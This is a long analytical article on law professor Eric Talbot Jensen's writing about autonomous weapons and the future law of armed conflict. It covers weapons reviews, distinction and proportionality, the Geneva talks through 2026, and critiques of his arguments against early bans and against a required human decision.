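# Eric Talbot Jensen on autonomous weapons and the law of future warfare

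## Jensen's career and the rules he works with

Eric Talbot Jensen is a law professor at Brigham Young University in Utah and a former US Army lawyer. He writes about the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how wars are fought, and especially how those rules apply to new weapons. (Many lawyers call these rules international humanitarian law, and Jensen uses both names.) His best-known claim is about autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, Jensen (2020) argued that the law does not now require a human to decide to select and engage each target, because States have reached no consensus on whether one must. He added that States should keep developing such weapons because they could comply with the rules better than soldiers do today.

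### Career

Jensen spent twenty years in the Army, first as a cavalry officer and later as a judge advocate, or military lawyer, according to his Brigham Young University faculty profile, *Eric T. Jensen*. Judge advocates practice criminal law and advise commanders, and Jensen's curriculum vitae lists both kinds of work. In Alaska in 1995 and 1996, he prosecuted more than twenty courts-martial, the military's criminal trials. He then advised US forces in Tuzla, Bosnia, in 1996 and again in 1998, and between those postings he advised US and United Nations forces in Skopje, Macedonia. For the next two years, he trained units bound for Bosnia and Kosovo in the law they would apply there.

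His largest field post was Baghdad in 2004 and 2005. As deputy to the senior legal adviser, he counselled the commanders and staffs of a force of more than 25,000 soldiers and supervised over seventy lawyers, paralegals and support staff. From 2006 to 2009 he was the Army's chief of international law in Washington. He taught at Fordham University for two years and joined Brigham Young in 2011, then returned to government for a year in 2016 as special counsel to the General Counsel of the Defense Department, the department's top lawyer. Since 2016 he has also been a senior fellow of the Lieber Institute, the West Point military academy's centre for the law of land warfare.

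Jensen also belonged to the expert groups behind both Tallinn Manuals, according to the Lieber Institute's *Prof Eric Talbot Jensen*. The manuals, published in 2013 and 2017, set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations, but they are not legally binding. Jensen carried their method over to autonomous weapons, taking rules that diplomats wrote with bombs and artillery in mind and asking what they require of software.

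Jensen has also worked on targeting law in a court case. In 2011 he was an expert consultant for the defence in the appeal of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whom the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted, partly over the shelling of towns. The appeals judges acquitted Gotovina in 2012.

Jensen's field experience shows in his writing. In *The human nature of international humanitarian law* (2018), a post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), he remarks that few people who have been in armed conflict would claim that mistakes never happen, and much of his case for machines starts from human error. A sceptic might instead trace his views to his employer, since he has spent most of his working life in or near the legal service of one military, which has an interest in keeping its options open. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed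 Conflict*, another 2020 article, carries the usual notice that the opinions are his and not necessarily the government's. The connection is relevant, but it does not settle whether any of his premises is false.

### The rules of an attack

Jensen holds that an autonomous weapon is lawful if it can apply the existing rules, so its lawfulness depends largely on what those rules require.

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. A platoon that takes fire from a farmhouse may shoot at the gunmen inside, but not at the farmer running out of the back door.

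Proportionality concerns civilians who are not the target of an attack. A lawful attack may still kill some of them, but an attacker must hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander might lawfully shell an enemy headquarters at some risk to a watchman next door, but could not lawfully flatten a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. The test depends on what the attacker expects before the attack, and it compares harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. In the 2018 post, Jensen calls this balancing perhaps the most "human" part of the decision.

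Precautions in attack are the duties to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For example, a drone crew tracking a truckload of rockets must hold fire if a bus full of children pulls up alongside and the expected deaths become excessive.

The international lawyer Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that attackers have to verify a target before they assess proportionality, because proportionality only comes up once they are aiming at a military objective. A soldier with a rifle can easily follow this order, but it is harder with a weapon that finds its target some time after launch, because the person who launched it cannot have finished weighing the harm from an attack on an object that nobody had yet identified.

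Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies all these rules, requires a State to conduct a weapons review before fielding a new weapon, to determine whether it could use the weapon lawfully. Reviewers would have to reject a rocket so inaccurate that a crew firing at an enemy battery would be just as likely to hit the town behind it.

Jensen considers this step very important. In his account, testing must show that an autonomous weapon can apply the law correctly on the battlefield, and no State may field one that fails. The reviewer of a rifle asks whether a soldier can use it lawfully, but the reviewer of an autonomous weapon must ask whether the weapon itself can tell fighters from civilians.

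Väljataga and Liivoja, who edited a 2021 volume on autonomous cyber capabilities to which Jensen contributed, explain that the review matters more for autonomous systems because their design settles in advance much of what a person would otherwise decide when using them. They suggest that lawyers may have to give up the strict distinction between weapons law, which considers a weapon in the abstract, and targeting law, which considers its use in a particular attack. They also report that the ICRC and the United Nations' disarmament research institute have questioned whether national review procedures are ready for the new technologies. If those doubts are sound, the review, which is Jensen's main safeguard, is less effective in practice than in principle.

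These rules bind States through treaties or customary law. A treaty binds only the States that have joined it, while a customary rule binds States without a treaty when they generally follow it and accept it as law. The distinction matters for an American lawyer because the United States signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it. It still accepts much of the Protocol as custom, including the core of the rules on distinction and proportionality. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) treats the Protocol's main provision on precautions as custom that binds every State, and Sari takes the same view of the duty to verify targets.

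The legal duty to review weapons is less certain. The United States reviews its weapons under its own military regulations, but lawyers dispute whether customary international law requires this of States that, like the United States, are not party to the Protocol. Jensen's flat statement that every weapon must pass a review is therefore easier to defend for parties to the Protocol than for his own country.

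Custom is also why Jensen pays close attention to what governments say. No treaty expressly states that a human must choose each target, so anyone who thinks the law requires this must either read the requirement into the existing rules, as the ICRC does, or show that States generally accept it.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomy. Jensen contrasts several definitions and suspects that the one people choose influences the position they take.

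The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a human activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal. The weapon applies force when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. This doesn't require artificial intelligence. The definition includes land mines but excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already picked.

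Jensen adopts a different definition, which he takes from the legal scholar Tim McFarland. A system is autonomous when it has an encoded representation of a goal and can act within its environment to pursue that goal. In his chapter in the volume by Väljataga and Liivoja, McFarland adds that the system must be able to sense its surroundings, have some means of changing them, and have a way of choosing among those means as conditions change. A thermostat does all this in a small way, and so did James Watt's governor for steam engines, around 1788. McFarland treats autonomy as a matter of degree and rejects the idea that autonomous systems form a separate class of machine.

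McFarland also treats a weapon's programming as a form of human control. Suppose a cyber weapon is instructed to damage any database that matches a stored description and otherwise to keep searching. In his view, the developers chose the targets when they wrote the description, and the program carries out that choice, though the weapon may appear to be choosing. He takes the same view of software that learns, because its developers also intended it to learn.

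In the introduction to his article, Jensen describes the ability to select and attack targets without human intervention as the key aspect of autonomy, which is close to the ICRC's wording. He gives McFarland's definition a little later, with the explanation that such weapons may be subject to human control but may also work without constant, or even decisive, human control. He then excludes "cognitive" weapons but includes weapons that use machine learning to adjust how they decide.

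Two weapons already in service show why the choice matters. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other States have since adopted it. Sari notes that during an engagement it searches, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input. Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, in effect a drone that serves as its own warhead. Its operator assigns it an area, and it circles there until it detects an enemy radar to strike. The latest version can stay airborne for up to nine hours.

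Phalanx and Harpy meet both definitions. A missile that steers itself to a ship the pilot has chosen meets McFarland's, because it has a goal and acts on it, but not the ICRC's. The two definitions make different facts look important. The ICRC's emphasizes that no human picked the particular missile or radar to attack, so the conditions of use matter most. The ICRC says militaries mostly use such weapons against objects that are military by nature, keep them away from civilians, and have an operator watching who can intervene. Phalanx fits that description well. Harpy fits it less well because it roams, and a radar it finds in the eighth hour may have civilians around it who were not there at launch. Under McFarland's definition, both weapons carry out choices that people made beforehand, though those choices leave more undecided for Harpy.

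The word "select" is also hard to apply. Harpy's operator chooses a category of target, enemy radars, and the weapon finds a specific one. Sari asks whether choosing the category counts as selecting a target. If it does, even Harpy does not select its targets entirely without human intervention.

Jensen cites Harpy and Phalanx in a footnote to his claim that the States negotiating in Geneva have not accepted any legal requirement of human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. If they count as autonomous weapons, navies have relied on such weapons for more than forty years. That is real evidence that the law tolerates machines that select missiles as targets, but much weaker evidence that it would tolerate machines that must distinguish fighters from civilians. McFarland's sliding scale includes both kinds of machine, and it is easy to forget how far apart they are on it.

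### The Geneva talks

Governments have been arguing about this in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its parties first held three annual meetings of experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and Jensen testified at the second, in 2015. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has continued the work, and it adopted its latest final report in September 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single State can block a text. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that 128 States were in the talks and that the text before them was non-binding. One dispute is over whether new law is needed. The ICRC wants binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, while the United Kingdom argued in 2019 that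 nobody had produced clear evidence that existing law is inadequate. Another dispute is over human control. Germany and Greece think the law already requires a degree of it in selecting and engaging targets, while the United States regards it as one useful means of complying with the law and not as an end in itself. Delegations that favour a control requirement still have to agree on what it would contain. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, reported that early in 2026 one delegation wanted to prohibit every system that does not allow for meaningful human control, and others complained that earlier language on predictability and reliability had disappeared from the draft.

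## Whether law can be written before the weapons exist

Before the Geneva talks began, Jensen (2013) argued in *Future War, Future Law*, a keynote speech to a law journal's symposium, that existing law would probably suffice for most future conflicts. He said some rules would still have to change and that States should start changing them before the weapons arrived.

Jensen began with the cautionary example of the crossbow, which the Lateran Council of 1139 is traditionally said to have outlawed, at least between Christians, because it let a trained peasant kill a knight from a distance. The ban failed almost immediately. Jensen concluded that lawyers cannot simply declare a weapon illegal and expect everyone to comply, and this lesson shapes much of what he later wrote about bans.

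### Places, actors and means

In the speech, Jensen sorts the coming changes by where people fight, who fights and what they fight with. He observes that armies have always fought where people can breathe, which has meant on land, on the surface of the sea and lately in the air. Machines do not need air, so he expects fighting to spread to the seabed, underground and into space. A 1967 treaty already limits military activity in space, and a 1971 treaty keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, but both bind only States. If an armed group began operating in one of these areas, States would have to decide whether to keep staying out. Jensen expects them to move in, and suggests that a new rule might keep such areas open to States while letting them exclude everyone else. He is predicting what States will want, and offers little argument that they would be right to want it.

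Jensen's main example of new actors is Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, which hackers probably do when they cut an army's commanders off from their troops. If the hackers work through thousands of other people's computers, some lent willingly and others hijacked without their owners' knowledge, the State under attack has almost no way to tell the willing owners from the unwitting ones in time. Jensen asks whom the State may target and leaves the question open.

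Jensen's example for means of warfare is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. A bomb destroys itself when it goes off, but malware survives, and anyone who finds it can rebuild it and use it on civilians. It is unclear whether a commander must count those possible later victims when weighing the harm of an attack. Jensen sees several ways to read the duty of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It might forbid such weapons outright, require the commander to estimate how likely reuse is, or require only that the commander do everything feasible to prevent reuse. The first reading would rule out a great deal of cyber warfare and the last would rule out very little, so the gap in the law is significant. The experts Jensen consulted disagreed widely about it.

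In the speech, Jensen treated autonomous weapons both as means of warfare and as actors. He predicted that they would eventually become the predominant actors on the battlefield, and said it was a matter of when, not if.

### Ostriches and butterflies

Jensen (2014) turned the speech into a long article, *The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict*. It starts from the common view that the law of war is always a generation behind. The Geneva Convention that protects civilians, for instance, dates from 1949, after the Second World War had killed tens of millions of them. Jensen accepts that the law has lagged but denies that it has to keep doing so. Military planners prepare for threats that do not exist yet, and he thinks lawyers can do the same.

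Jensen wants the law to adapt to new weapons, preferably ahead of them. His article's subtitle is "Ostriches, Butterflies, and Nanobots". The ostrich stands for people who say that the current rules are enough and that new weapons must fit them or stay unused. The butterfly, *Heliconius*, is his model for how the law should adapt. It feeds on the passion vine, and as the vine evolved poisons, the butterfly evolved the ability to absorb them and use them against its own predators. Nanobots, or microscopic robots, are among the weapons he has in mind.

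Jensen considers the objection that governments could wait for new weapons to appear and then react faster. Waiting would let them see what a weapon does before they regulate it, and would keep their options open. Jensen answers that lawyers have to review a weapon while engineers are still developing it. If no existing rule clearly fits, each reviewer has to use personal discretion, and different countries will apply the law differently. He also fears that a rigid law would encourage "lawfare", the use of law as a weapon against opponents who obey it.

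The article's running example comes from a story in *The Atlantic*. A student called Samantha catches what seems to be flu and spreads it around Harvard, where the president of the United States is about to speak. The virus does the other students little harm, but someone has designed it to kill the president, the only person with a particular DNA sequence.

Jensen uses the story to show how biological weapons would strain the rules on distinction and proportionality. Most of those rules apply only to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence. It is unclear whether giving someone a mild illness counts as an act of violence. It is also unclear when the attack on the president takes place. If it happens only when the virus begins to work on him, just as a mine attack happens only when the mine explodes, then it harms nobody else, so there is no civilian harm to weigh. Jensen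 thinks that result defeats the purpose of the law, since thousands of civilians have carried the weapon.

Jensen predicts nanotechnology will produce machines small enough to enter the body, where they could collect information or release a toxin. A swarm might cross a border and wait months for a signal. The definition of attack is again hard to apply, because the swarm resembles a spy until someone triggers it. The requirement that fighters wear a distinctive sign and carry their arms openly is also hard to apply, because a nanobot's victim will not see the sender's uniform, so Jensen suggests marking the weapon instead. He raises a related problem with camouflage that projects images. Disguising a tank as scenery is lawful, but disguising it as a family car may be perfidy, the crime of abusing the protection that the law gives to civilians.

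Jensen expected robots to strain the law's assumption that a person makes the decision to kill, and its rules about who is responsible for an unlawful death. He thought an international ban was unlikely, so he urged States to begin working out how the law should adapt.

The virus example gives Jensen's argument less support than it seems to, because existing law may already cover it. He acknowledges in a footnote that some lawyers think existing treaties prohibit genetic weapons. One of these treaties is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which covers biological agents whatever their origin or method of production, unless they have a peaceful purpose. The clearest rule about Samantha's virus may therefore be a ban that diplomats wrote before anyone could have made it. Jensen replies that not everyone accepts this reading and that the treaties would not deter terrorists, but an updated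 law of armed conflict would hardly deter them more.

### Cyber warfare as a rehearsal

In *Resolving Cyber Issues Sets the State for Future Weapons*, a short companion piece from 2013, Jensen took a position between those who think current law can regulate cyber warfare unchanged and those who want new laws. Malware that infects hundreds of thousands of computers to damage one raises much the same question as Samantha's virus. If States settled that question for computers, he argued, they could apply the answer to biology, nanotechnology and robots.

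The attempt to settle the law on cyber operations has not gone especially well. Most of the experts who wrote the first Tallinn Manual thought that an operation which stops a system from functioning could count as an attack, but states have since disagreed. France said in 2019 that disabling a system can be an attack even if the effect is temporary, while Israel said in 2020 that an attack requires expected physical damage. More than a decade after the post, French and Israeli commanders still get different answers about whether switching off a civilian network is an attack.

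Jensen claims that existing law suffices in most conflicts. He is probably right, since most wars involve rifles, artillery and other weapons that the rules already fit. But counting conflicts does not account for how destructive each one is. Jensen also expects the new technologies to spread first among advanced nations, so the few conflicts in which the law is unclear could include the most destructive ones.

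Jensen's predictions have a mixed record so far. In 2014 he asked whether a government could mobilise civilians over social media without making them lose their protection from attack. Ukraine did something close to this in February 2022, when its digital minister publicly recruited volunteers worldwide into an "IT Army" to attack Russian websites. Jensen also foresaw States hiring private armies, and Russia's Wagner Group fought much of the battle for Bakhmut. Cheap drones have spread as he expected. But no army is known to have used nanobots, a weapon keyed to one person's DNA, or the artificial earthquakes and tsunamis that he thought underground weapons would probably cause. He did best with technologies that were already cheap and in use when he wrote. He was looking several decades ahead, so some of his other predictions may still come true.

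### What signalling means

In *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, Jensen (2015) developed an idea from the 2014 article into a case against early bans. By signalling, he means that governments and engineers can learn from the existing law of armed conflict (LOAC), long before any battle, which designs they will be able to use lawfully.

Law can influence a weapon's design through the weapons review, in which a military lawyer compares the proposed design and its intended use with earlier weapons and with the basic rules. If the lawyer finds a problem, the developer has to alter the weapon or abandon it. A team building an armed robot would learn at this stage that the robot would be unlawful if it could not direct its fire at military targets. Legal advisers review the weapon again when commands come to use it, and experience in the field informs the next design. For a weapon with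 no precedent, Jensen relies on general principles and on the Martens Clause, a century-old treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and "the public conscience" where no specific rule exists.

On this view, an early legal statement can have considerable effect, because changing a design costs less than changing weapons already in service. That effect depends on reviewers who can understand the weapon and developers who listen to them.

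Jensen supports the argument with the example of the 1899 Hague conference, where governments considered a permanent ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. They knew too little about the technology, so they settled for a five-year moratorium. In 1907 they renewed it until the end of the next peace conference, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign, and the First World War prevented that conference from meeting. Jensen concludes that the restriction on a useful weapon did not survive a major war, and that the delegates had been wise to study the weapon before banning it.

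The law on submarines followed a similar course. At the 1921 Washington naval conference, the British delegate Lord Balfour argued for a ban because he was sure that navies would use submarines to destroy merchant ships illegally. Other governments refused, but they later agreed that a submarine, like a surface warship, must not normally sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. About forty States accepted this rule under a 1936 protocol, but both sides almost completely disregarded it in the Second World War. Jensen blames the rule, which was impractical for submarines, and concludes that the existing principle of distinction could have prevented the atrocities Balfour feared.

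That conclusion is hard to accept. Balfour predicted attacks on merchant shipping, and German and American submarines later sank merchant ships without warning on an enormous scale. Perhaps the principle of distinction could have prevented this, but it did not. The history of aircraft, which Jensen also cites, does not support him either. Governments never adopted the air warfare rules that experts drafted in 1923, so only customary rules governed the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and more specific rules came afterwards. These cases are good evidence that States will not give up a very effective weapon, but not that existing law was enough to control it.

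### The exchange in Geneva

Jensen presented this history to the Convention's experts in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists him on a panel about humanitarian law on 15 April, alongside the British weapons lawyer William Boothby and Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban, replied in the same session.

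In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Goose said he saw no relevance in century-old proposals about balloons and submarines and preferred recent precedents. The CCW had banned blinding laser weapons in advance in 1995, despite opposition that he considered much stronger than any yet seen in the debate over autonomous weapons. He said military lawyers had also called bans on landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unachievable, but States banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. He expected a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons within "a matter of a few years".

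The landmine and cluster munition treaties show that confident lawyers can be wrong about what governments will accept. They are weak evidence on whether a weapon can be banned in advance, because armies had already used both weapons for decades. The treaties have also proved less secure than they seemed in 2015, and their recent history looks a lot like Jensen's example of the crossbow. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and by early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had left the landmine treaty.

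Blinding lasers are therefore Goose's best example. Jensen concedes that States successfully limited them at a very early stage, but he calls such examples extremely rare. The question is whether autonomous weapons are more like blinding lasers or submarines.

In military value, autonomous weapons are closer to submarines than to blinding lasers. An army that gives up blinding lasers can still stop an enemy soldier in many other ways. Autonomy is harder to replace because, as Jensen points out, the radio link to a human operator is a weakness, and a weapon that needs no link can keep working when the enemy jams radio signals. Governments seemed aware of this in 2015. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), an account of the meeting by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that no State said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. However, the United States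 and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them, and Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no such plans but did not support a ban.

Lasers were also easier to define. The 1995 protocol prohibits weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs or shooting down drones. Nobody has found an equally clear definition for autonomy. Wareham reports that at the 2015 meeting the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the definition straightforward, but France found the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague. A broad ban might prohibit the Phalanx guns that navies already rely on. A ban confined to weapons that select people as targets would be easier to draft and would restrict armies less, so it would resemble the laser ban more closely.

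Verifying compliance is difficult for blinding lasers and more difficult for autonomous weapons. The laser protocol has no inspectors, but a soldier blinded by a laser is at least evidence that someone used one. A drone strike can look the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Russell thought inspectors could tell by examining the hardware and software, but a government would first have to let them in, and it could change the software after they left.

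On all these points, Jensen's analogy fits a comprehensive ban better than Goose's does. There is still no ban at the end of 2026, which also favours Jensen's view.

The two men were closer than the exchange suggests, however. Both believe that armies will use almost any effective weapon they acquire. Jensen infers that bans are usually futile, while Goose infers that a ban has to come before anyone fields the weapon. They also agree that the law alone does not settle the question. Jensen limits his argument to the law and accepts that moral or political objections might be decisive. Goose told the delegates that the problem was not primarily one of humanitarian law and put ethical concerns first, so Jensen's history does not address his main objection.

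### Early law without an early ban

Jensen's 2014 and 2015 articles are in some tension. In 2014 he criticised the "ostrich" view that current rules are sufficient, but a year later he called proposed bans premature because current rules are sufficient to guide developers. He first argued that the law need not lag behind weapons, then observed that law often regulates weapons most effectively after armies have used them and States have reviewed the results. He also wrote in 2014 that a lawyer reviewing a truly novel weapon lacked clear rules and might reach an arbitrary decision, whereas in 2015 he considered general principles adequate guidance.

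The most plausible way to reconcile the articles' support for early law with their opposition to early bans is to distinguish clarifying a rule from prohibiting a weapon. States could agree now on what counts as an attack, or on whether a commander must consider the reuse of malware, without giving up any technology. If they got it wrong, they could correct the rule later. A mistaken ban would do more harm, because it might deprive armies of a weapon that spares civilians, or lead them to ignore the law when war comes.

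But the distinction does not show that every early ban is a mistake. A ban gives developers a much clearer signal than a general principle that each government's lawyers interpret for themselves. Governments can also ban a weapon temporarily. The balloon moratorium gave them time to learn about a weapon before deciding, and Jensen treats it as a sensible response to ignorance. Wareham notes that by 2015 a United Nations human rights expert had proposed a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons until States agreed on new law. In his article, Jensen argues against banning such weapons too soon, but he never explains why a moratorium was suitable for balloons and would not be for autonomous weapons.

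## Whether the law requires a human to decide

If the law of armed conflict required a person to choose each target, fully autonomous weapons would already be unlawful and nobody would need to negotiate a ban. In his 2018 post for the ICRC, Jensen approached the question of whether it does by asking whether the law is meant to give the victims of war the best protection possible or only the best protection humanly possible.

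### Best possible or best humanly possible

Under the "humanly possible" standard, a person must make every legal judgment about an attack, and the law accepts the mistakes people make. Engineers could still build software that helps a commander see and think, but they would have no reason to build a weapon that decides for itself, since no army could lawfully use it.

Under the "best possible" standard, only the result matters. Jensen imagines a weapon that draws on sensors spread across a whole area and picks out a hostile fighter in a crowd from details no soldier could observe. If it reached the right answer more often than soldiers do, it would not matter that no human had applied the rule. Such a weapon would also have no fear or anger and would not get tired.

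Jensen complains that people who doubt the technology often skip the legal question. They may be right that no machine can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, but that doesn't show the law would forbid a machine that could. His complaint is fair, and it is why the rest of his argument is about law rather than engineering.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the "best possible" standard implies. Suppose that in 1,000 engagements soldiers misidentify 30 targets, each for a different reason, while a machine misidentifies only 20, each time because it mistakes an irrigation pipe on a farmer's shoulder for a rocket launcher.

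Under the "best possible" standard, the army may use the machine, and probably should, because it lowers the error rate from 3% to 2%. But that average depends on how many farmers with pipes the machine met. If there were 25 of them among the 1,000 engagements, the machine was wrong about four in every five. In a farming district at planting time, where 250 people in 1,000 might be carrying pipes, it would make about 200 mistakes, while soldiers would still make about 30. Every copy of the machine would also make the same mistake on the same morning, before anyone had noticed the pattern.

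A single cause also has an advantage, because once engineers find it, one correction could remove nearly all of the machine's errors. No army can train its soldiers out of thirty unrelated mistakes that quickly. The standard does not specify whether the army may field the machine before the correction, or which places and seasons the average should cover.

It also leaves open whether to count errors or harm to civilians. Jensen writes that what matters is applying the rule correctly more often, or causing less death and injury to civilians, as if these went together. But the machine could make fewer errors and still kill more people. If each of its 20 errors kills four people and each of the soldiers' 30 errors kills two, the machine kills 80 people and the soldiers kill 60.

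Jensen compares people with machines, but an army could also have a person check the machine's choices. If the checker caught 12 of the 20 errors and never overruled a correct decision, 8 errors would remain, and the "best possible" standard would then require a human. Real checkers may do much worse. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how a targeting system called Lavender gave Israeli operators in Gaza tens of thousands of names. The operators often spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving a strike, although the system had a reported error rate of 10%.

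Errors in proportionality decisions are even harder to count. Whether someone is a fighter is a question of fact, so testers can score a machine's answers. Jensen suggests that the best proportionality decision is the one that causes the least collateral damage while still accomplishing the mission. But the rule prohibits attacks whose harm is excessive for the advantage gained, and even the least harmful way of taking a minor objective can break it. Experienced commanders disagree about such cases, so testers have no agreed answers to score against.

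Existing law requires feasible precautions and reasonable judgments, not the "best possible" result. If it required the best possible result, an ordinary rifleman would be acting unlawfully as soon as a more accurate machine was available. Jensen mentions that some people will argue for a duty to develop such machines, but he does not say that they would have to replace soldiers. The "best possible" standard is more convincing as a reason to permit autonomous weapons than as a description of current law.

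### The argument from disagreement

In his 2020 article on human judgment, Jensen made a more strictly legal argument, which he restated briefly in his article on precautions. In outline, it runs like this:

1. States make international law, through treaties and custom.
2. No treaty expressly says that a human must decide to select and engage each target.
3. States disagree about whether the law requires this, so custom does not require it either.
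4. The law therefore does not currently require a human decision.
5. States should therefore keep developing weapons that use machine learning and artificial intelligence, which promise better compliance with the law.

The conclusion in step 4 concerns only the present. Jensen accepts that States may one day agree on a requirement.

For step 3, Jensen relies largely on government statements from 2019. Germany and Greece favoured human control but largely left open what that control would involve. The United Kingdom wanted safeguards throughout a weapon's life, from development to use, and thought it unhelpful to concentrate on the moment of selecting and engaging a target. It said that direct human involvement in every action might be neither practical nor desirable.

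Paul Ney, then General Counsel of the US Defense Department, went furthest in a speech to an Israeli military conference that May, where he called human control useful but not "an end in itself". He saw no intrinsic value in operating a weapon by hand, and he warned against inventing principles that would stigmatise technology that could improve compliance with the law. Jensen adopts this position almost entirely.

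Much of the disagreement in these statements is about how much control people need and when they should exercise it. Governments that disagree on those points can still agree that some control is needed. Three of the four governments wanted some form of human control, and Ney called it useful.

The phrase "meaningful human control" was an attempt to state a common minimum. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen quotes, derive it from the ideas that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding why, is not really in control. The phrase is clearly weak as a legal requirement because nobody has settled whose control it requires. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof points out that the commander who writes the rules of engagement, the commander who orders an attack and the soldier who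 carries it out each exercise a different kind of control.

### Rules that may already require a human

The ICRC objects to step 2. It holds that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgments specific to the situation. Weapons that use artificial intelligence must therefore leave those people able to make these judgments. On this view, States do not need to reach a new consensus on human judgment, because rules they accepted long ago already require it.

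Jensen replies that the rules prescribe an analysis and not who must perform it. He quotes the Japanese scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's human-centred approach as a product of its history. Diplomats wrote for human decision-makers in 1977 because there were no others. (What they meant by "those who plan or decide upon an attack" belongs with the rules on precautions.)

Road traffic law faced a similar question because the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic states that every moving vehicle must have a driver. When automated cars arrived, governments amended the treaty rather than dismiss the rule as an old assumption, and since 2022 an approved automated driving system can satisfy the requirement. This suggests that States should change a human-centred rule openly if they want machines to take over. But the comparison also helps the other side, because Additional Protocol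 I has no sentence as plain as the one about drivers.

The ICRC's objection also exposes a gap in Jensen's reasoning. Disagreement among States about whether a customary rule exists is good evidence that it does not, but a treaty still has a meaning when States disagree about it, and the more permissive reading is not correct by default. For example, France and Israel disagree about whether disabling a computer network is an attack, but that does not make Israel's more permissive reading right. Jensen therefore needs an argument about what the existing rules mean, and he cannot get one from the disagreement in Geneva.

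Still, the ICRC's reading does not clearly require a person to approve each target. An officer who sends a Harpy against radars in an empty desert for twenty minutes may have made all the necessary judgments before launch. That becomes harder to believe the longer the weapon flies and the busier the area below it.

Human Rights Watch challenges the assumption behind steps 1 and 2 that whatever States have not forbidden is allowed. Its 2018 report *Heed the Call* relied on the Martens Clause, first proposed at the Hague in 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that machines cannot feel compassion or respect the value of a life, so leaving them to kill would violate the principles of humanity. As evidence of public conscience, it cited opinion polls and statements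 by governments, scientists and religious leaders.

Jensen can't easily dismiss the Martens Clause, because in 2015 he relied on it himself as a guide for lawyers reviewing weapons with no precedent. But outlawing a class of weapons is a larger role than guiding a review, and lawyers have long disputed whether the clause can do it alone. The International Court of Justice considered the clause in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons and still found no comprehensive ban on them in treaty or custom. If the clause did not clearly outlaw nuclear weapons, it is hard to see how it clearly outlaws autonomous ones. Polls are uncertain evidence too, since someone who opposes "killer robots" may be picturing a machine that hunts people and have no objection to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

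### The state of the talks in 2026

Jensen's third step needs checking against what States have done since he wrote. By 2025 the chair of the expert group in Geneva had a draft that used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegates spent part of their September session debating what the phrase meant, and that 42 States said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that the number had risen above 70.

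The UN General Assembly voted by a similar majority in December 2024, 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 to 5. The United States, which had supported the earlier resolution, joined Russia in voting against this one. Assembly resolutions do not bind States, though they can be evidence of what States accept as law. These two called for talks but did not declare that existing law requires a human to choose each target.

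According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 States at the expert group's March 2026 session supported a binding standard of human control, from a weapon's design to its use. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that a fixed threshold would suit some systems and hamper others. A gun defending a base against drones, for example, may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city.

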